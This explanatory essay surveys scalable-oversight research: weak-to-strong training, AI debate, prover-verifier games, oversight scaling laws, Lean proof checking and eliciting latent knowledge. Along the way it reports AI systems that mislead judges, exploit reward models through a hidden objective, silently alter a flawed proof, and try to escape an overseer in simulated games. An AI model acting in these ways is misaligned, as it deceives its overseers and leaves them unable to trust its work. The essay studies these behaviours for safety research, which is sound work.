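The central worry is that the stronger model will learn to imitate its weaker supervisor's errors. Training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit it would reproduce every mistake and perform no better than the supervisor.

As with the models that imitated weak chess players, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but systematic ones don't. If a supervisor that sorts restaurant reviews takes all sarcastic praise literally, the student can learn to do the same. Human errors often follow patterns like this, which a model trained on human writing can easily learn. A superhuman system might therefore learn to give the answer a human rater would give, even when it could produce a more accurate one, and the rater would not notice the error.

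Burns and colleagues found signs of this. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the labels. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered, but finding that moment requires correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman system. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did.

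The researchers also changed the training loss to reinforce the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change worked because the student's confident predictions were mostly right. The same training would presumably make a student more certain of any misconception it already held with confidence.

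Later work supports the view that most of the gain comes from what the student already knows. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of copies of language models saved at different points in pretraining. Students became able to outperform their supervisors fairly abruptly once pretraining had gone far enough. Their theory also predicts that a student will improve and then stall at a level set by the supervisor's bias. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats weak labels as a way to bring out knowledge the student already has.

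More labels from the same supervisor can make the results worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that in experiments with language models, adding examples labelled by a weaker teacher eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the strong model shouldn't train on weak labels for too long, and that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated. So a company that paid for ten times as many human ratings might get a model that copies its raters more closely.

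*Trust Functions* (2026) reports the most impressive recent results. Its method uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. In several subjects, students did almost as well as students trained on correct answers, and each student could then supervise a stronger one. But the method cannot be used with human supervisors, because it requires developers to read the supervisor's internal activity, which they can do for a small language model but not for a person.

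### How a debate works

Another approach is to help the judge make fewer mistakes. People may miss a flaw in an answer but recognise it once someone points it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to point out flaws in each other's answers. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns arguing, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, and both improve through self-play. Like iterated amplification, the method aims to extend a person's judgement to questions too hard for that person to answer alone.

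Their example is the question of where the judge should go on holiday.

1. Alice, one of the systems, proposes Alaska.
2. Bob, the other, proposes Bali. It is warmer, so the judge now prefers Bali.
3. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge goes back to Alaska.
4. Bob replies that an express service delivers passports in two weeks.
5. Alice has no answer to this and gives up, so Bali wins.

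The judge would have been wrong to stop after Alice's point about the passport. The debate ends only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It can still be short because each side gives only its best reply to the last point, not everything relevant to holidays. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

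A debate can settle questions that would take the judge far too long to work through. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. They divide that half in the same way and continue. After 20 rounds one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

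In theory, a judge who can make only quick checks can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes in those checks. With human judges, whether debate works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show where this holds.

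### Arguments too long to check

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew which of Alice's figures was false. But a dishonest debater can choose an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with the question of whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob may know that Alice is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But to identify the false claim, he would have to factor the number. If he picks a range at random, he has a 1% chance of being right, and a judge who doesn't understand the tests will probably believe Alice.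 Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so this kind of argument takes her little effort.

The original theory avoided such problems by allowing the honest debater practically unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more.

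Prover-estimator debate deals with hidden flaws by having Bob estimate the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. In the example, he could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. Together, those estimates imply that one claim is probably false, so they don't support Alice's conclusion. To win, Alice has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and she can't do that without knowing where the factor is. The proof covers only arguments whose conclusions don't change with tiny errors in the estimates, which excludes many long chains of reasoning.

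### Debates in front of people and models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with language models as debaters. The models argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

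| Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate, because the added skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. This is a good argument for having a second system argue the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of AI resembles consultancy, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

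The results depend on those verified quotations because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could otherwise have invented a different story. The judges lacked only the text, since people who could read the stories had all answered these questions correctly. The experiment therefore shows that debate can give a judge missing information, but not that it can help with reasoning the judge couldn't do.

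Debate has done less well when the judge can already see everything relevant. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting, but didn't find that it clearly beat judges answering without help. A clear improvement over those judges would have been strong evidence for debate. The paper also notes that consultancy is easy to beat, because half the consultants defend a wrong answer.

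*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. One model argued for its own solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that saw the whole problem judged the solution. In one of the five pairs of debater model and judge, the debaters' model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%. In three of the pairs, adding the critic made the judge clearly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale with the main prompts. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is useful in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model bad reasoning.

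In the other two pairs the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge treated its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Longer arguments didn't help in any pair. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so developers could probably get it with less computation from a single written critique. With only five pairs, the explanation for the failures is still tentative.

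In the newest experiment with people, debate modestly improved their judgement. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Each question had two possible answers, so even after a debate people did only a little better than guessing. Groups of judges who combined their answers in a weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

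Debate helped only some model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a debate among themselves, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened in more varied groups.

Training with debate has had mixed results so far. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another experiment, reinforcement learning with a weaker judge made debaters more accurate in mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

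### Training for solutions that people can check

If training can teach a model to exploit a judge, it might also teach a model to make the judge's work easier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions got longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, because the reward did not favour clear writing. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

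The researchers then trained models in a game with three roles. A verifier, much smaller than the others, estimates whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. A sneaky prover earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions, including the sneaky prover's earlier tricks.
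2. The provers train against the new verifier, so the sneaky one has to find subtler tricks and the helpful one has to write solutions that the verifier can tell apart from them.

After several rounds, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to judge as the original model's and considerably more accurate, but still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax". They think it may be avoidable if one model solves the problem in whatever way works best and another rewrites the solution for people to check. That would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's chain of thought. But people would then check only the answer and learn little about how the first model reached it or what it was trying to do.

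Training against a small verifier model made solutions clearer to people, which is surprising because people took no part in the game. Training worked well when the verifier had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computation, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, perhaps because it could follow reasoning that people couldn't.

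The sneaky prover also improved, and people found its mistakes harder to spot in later rounds, although that part of the human testing had design flaws. The same training therefore produces a model that is good at misleading people. Developers could use that model to train better checkers, but would have to keep it out of the product. The game also needs known answers to decide which prover to reward. It could work well for mathematics and programming, but tasks such as designing a pension plan have no agreed correct answers.

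### What happens as the gap widens

No judge can supervise a system that is arbitrarily more capable, so developers need to know how quickly oversight gets worse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They gave each model an Elo rating for each side of each game, and compared these with its rating for general ability. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

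p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 1 time in 11. The researchers used the trends in these ratings to estimate the overseer's chance of winning against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side that is right | 51.7% |
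| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The trends in debate are more encouraging than its overall result, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at winning the judge over. In the backdoor game, ability helped the attackers much more than the overseers, mostly because stronger attackers more often wrote code that worked, not because they hid the backdoor better.

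Many plans for superhuman AI rely on supervision in stages. People would oversee a slightly stronger system, which would oversee a stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed:

chance of overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose overseer and opponent have equal chances when their general ability is equal, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. Across a gap of 400 points, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point stages lowers the overall chance of success to 6%, because each stage succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the overseer instead has a 600-point advantage in the game at equal ability, the overall chance of success is 76% with one stage, 83% with two and 80% with four.

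Adding stages can therefore help when the overseer's task is much easier than its opponent's, but not when the task favours the opponent. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of stages for each game, and they fall further as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues calculated them from single-stage games, assuming that the stages are independent. In a real chain, a system that had evaded its overseer would supervise the next system, so one failure could cause all the later ones.

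Burns and colleagues trained models in stages, using two models of intermediate size between the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. This helped with chess puzzles, where large gaps between supervisor and student had been the problem, but only slightly with language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

### Whether the judges were really outmatched

To put a judge at a disadvantage in an experiment, researchers can use a less capable judge or withhold information or time from a capable one. Only the less capable judge resembles a person supervising a superhuman system.

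| Experiment | The judge's disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Less capable models |
| Khan and colleagues | Withheld information: they couldn't read the story |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Less capable models, which on some tasks also couldn't read the text |
| Elasky and colleagues | Less capable models that saw everything |
| Carro and colleagues | People without specialist knowledge, and less capable models |
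| Kirchner and colleagues | Much smaller models, and people with only 45 seconds |
| Engels and colleagues | Less capable models, which in some debates also couldn't read the text |

The human judges never had to assess reasoning beyond human ability. Those in the story experiment lacked only the text, and those checking school mathematics lacked only time. The people judging claims about mirror life were at a greater disadvantage, but a biologist could have told them the answer.

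The experiments with weaker models are more relevant, because some of those judges couldn't have solved the problems themselves. But Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models had seen human-level performance on similar tasks in their pretraining text, which may have made it unusually easy for weak labels to bring that ability out. Human text contains no examples of superhuman performance. If a system learned a superhuman ability by trial and error, people's labels might be much less effective at getting it to use that ability as they intended.

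## Checking superhuman answers by proof and learning how they were found

People can trust a mathematical proof they don't understand if a computer has checked every step. That would let them use results from a system far more capable than any judge of its work. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of proofs that a computer could check, and hundreds more that had no such check.

### How Lean checks a proof

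Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code.

1. Someone writes the theorem as a precise statement, using definitions from a library. Human experts maintain the main one, Mathlib.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof. Some commands fill in routine steps automatically.
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and that the chain ends in the stated theorem.

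Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it and whether or not anyone understands it. Johan Commelin led a team that verified a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, who still had small doubts about his own proof. According to a 2026 presentation by Lean's developers, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

The kernel is itself software, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. Lean has had at least one such bug. Running several checkers written by different people can protect against this. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which quantities are hard to compute, passed three such checkers. An AI system might also cheat by adding an unproved assumption. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, compares the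 proof with a separately written statement and allows only assumptions on an approved list.

Running the check can also take more computing resources than the checker has. When Anthropic's agents produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, the company asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, and he could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

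### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people intended. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A programmer might write this for Lean's natural numbers, but those include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake will probably be noticed.

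A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the programmer accidentally required a to be a whole number strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem would be true only because no such number exists, and Lean would accept the proof.

How hard it is for people to check a statement depends mostly on how many new definitions it needs.

| Formal statement | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|
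| OpenAI's theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Nine lines, using Mathlib's own definition of the function |
| The Hodge conjecture, in a proposed version | More than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |
| Axiom Math's classification of the finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, in a file that imports over 250,000 |

Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions in the last case. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the company's software proved it. That is reasonable for a theorem this intricate, because a careless version would probably be false and so couldn't be proved. But a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the statement easier to prove.

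Experts can also disagree about whether a correct statement answers the original question. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as rigorous mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and were satisfied, though they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly rules out this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle that dispute, because both sides can accept all of the code.

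### When the explanation and the proof differ

A company may publish a written proof for people and a Lean version for a computer to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean version can be correct when the written proof is wrong. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

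Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

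This is another case of unfaithful reasoning. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who hopes to learn the method, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

### What mathematicians made of the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from a model it had not yet made public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some success on about 9%. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

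About 42% of the main results came with Lean code. However, Buzzard found that in roughly 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. By mid-November nobody had systematically compared the other Lean statements with their papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

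OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Such errors can spread because many of the papers rely on one another. For example, the release includes a claimed solution to the famous problem of whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. That solution depends on two other new results from the same release, and neither had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

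Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 papers in his own field and found seven of them relevant. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result on the Riemann zeta function would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The result excludes zeros from part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis allows them only on a central line, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

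Many readers couldn't follow the papers. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The release included a proof with Lean code, and her husband, Aaronson (2026), writes in *The Mathocalypse* that her first reaction was that it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it away if he had been reading it as a journal editor. But Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, thought the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work.

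Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors people had found, and most papers had few careful readers. The Lean results deserve much more confidence once someone has checked their statements. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the proofs, which they find very hard. OpenAI published only ten summaries of how the model reached its results, and a summary written afterwards may leave out what mattered.

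Checking could catch up quickly. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, could do it in 30 hours by November. Axiom Math, the start-up that formalised the classification of finite simple groups, says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so. The tools AI systems use to check their own work can therefore also improve on human checking.

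### Why most decisions have no proof

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In mathematics people choose the assumptions, but in most practical decisions they disagree about them or don't know them.

If an AI system designed the traffic lights for a city, engineers could prove that the software never shows green in two conflicting directions. The proof would cover every possible sequence of traffic, which testing could not. But it would assume that the lamps work and the sensors are accurate. It also wouldn't show that the design reduces accidents, because that depends on how impatient drivers behave. And nobody could prove that keeping buses on time is worth making pedestrians wait an extra 20 seconds.

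Formal proof is therefore useful for parts of a system that people can specify exactly, such as encryption or access to a bank account. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the broader tasks people have in mind for general AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". For those tasks, people may need to find out what the system knows.

### Asking a system what it knows

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system operates the locks and traps of a vault that holds a diamond, and people watch through a camera. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good.

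Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would still look good, but to make it, the predictor would probably have to represent the theft somewhere in its internal numbers. That representation is the latent knowledge people would like to extract.

The obvious method is to train a second network, the reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for cases they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training.

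| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge | Reporter that predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a picture of it | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases look like the first two rows, but the last row matters most. If a few cases like the last row got into the training data, people would label them "Yes", and training would favour the wrong reporter. That reporter would have learned its supervisors' mistakes, as a strong student can from a weak supervisor.

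Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the translator and found a way each could fail. Better-informed labellers would catch more tricks, but a capable enough system could still produce one they would miss. Training could favour the simpler reporter, but the translator is simpler only if the predictor represents the world in a fairly similar way to us. If it represents the vault as trillions of interacting particles, finding the diamond in that representation may take more work than guessing what a person would say.

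They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and the problem may be easier in real networks. In the medical example that Anthropic traced, the model had an internal feature for pre-eclampsia, which a reporter could translate easily. A system that learned chemistry by trial and error might have no feature that corresponds to anything in a textbook. Reasoning differently from people can therefore make a system's knowledge harder to translate, whether or not the system also reasons better than people.

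### Reading the answer from inside

Researchers have tried to find truth in a model's internal activity without using human answers at all. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal numbers, to give the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ that minimise

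(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second discourages the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Training uses no labels for which statement is true, so people's false beliefs can't enter that way. On average, the probes were somewhat more accurate than the models' own answers.

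But other properties fit the formula as well as truth does, such as whether a particular person believes the statement. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues added irrelevant words to the statements and mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes often picked up the words or Alice's opinion instead of the truth. A probe that picks up Alice's opinion is worryingly similar to the reporter that says what a person would believe.

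Probes trained on correct labels do better. Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes of the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. The models had presumably learned the right answers before they learned to give wrong ones. People also knew the right answers and could check the probes against them, which nobody could do for a fact that only the system knew.

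In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal activity and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This is encouraging, though the teams knew there was something to find, and the objective was easy to put into words.

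Some neuroscientists think the brain shares information among its parts through a "global workspace". Wes Gurnee and colleagues took up that idea in an interpretability paper in July 2026. If a language model has something similar, overseers would have a natural place to look, because any information that many parts of the network use would have to pass through it. They would still miss anything the model did without sharing it widely, much as a monitor that reads the chain of thought can miss short reasoning.

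### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

People could also try to learn what the system has learned. Lisa Schut and colleagues attempted this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself.

1. They took positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the network's internal activity along both.
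2. They looked for a direction v in that activity, using as few components as possible, that satisfied v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ throughout. Here z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along the rejected one. They called each such direction a concept.
3. They kept a concept only if it was teachable. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept.
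4. They also required it to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied further examples with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. After studying the examples, all four chose AlphaZero's move more often, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

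That result suggests that the best human players can learn some superhuman knowledge, but the evidence is thin. Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, and the gains ranged from one puzzle to five. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines, so the players may have improved just by getting used to the puzzles. The researchers also never named or explained the concepts. The grandmasters had to infer them from examples, and agreeing with AlphaZero's next move doesn't prove that they understood the reason for it. Step 3 also selects for concepts that a weaker player can learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

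The evidence from Go covers far more people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They had a superhuman program estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it preferred, and scored the human move by the difference. The scores improved markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that had not been recorded in the same position before, and these new moves were more often good.

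Part of the improvement may come from memorising openings that programs recommend. The measure can't separate that from understanding, since any move the program rates highly scores well. Still, professionals were making better decisions in a game people had studied for thousands of years, and they were not just copying, because many of the moves were new. They had strong programs that anyone could consult at home and a clear result at the end of every game, advantages that few other fields offer.

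### Losing to a weak opponent

Someone who learns from a superhuman system also learns its blind spots. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that had learned by self-play. Ordinary amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

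Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo apparently didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones, though a human player would usually see it coming. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

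KataGo had played millions of games, but against copies of itself, which were unlikely to try such a clumsy plan. Its average skill was still superhuman because such positions hardly ever arose. This weakness also affects the study of professionals' moves, because a program that misjudges a position can mark a correct human move as a mistake, though this should make little difference on ordinary positions.

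Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024: training KataGo on positions of the dangerous kind, training it over several rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Go should be an easy place to fix such a weakness, since the rules are exact and the defender can practise without limit. The attacker's great advantage was unlimited practice against a fixed copy of its target, which anyone who can download a model also has.
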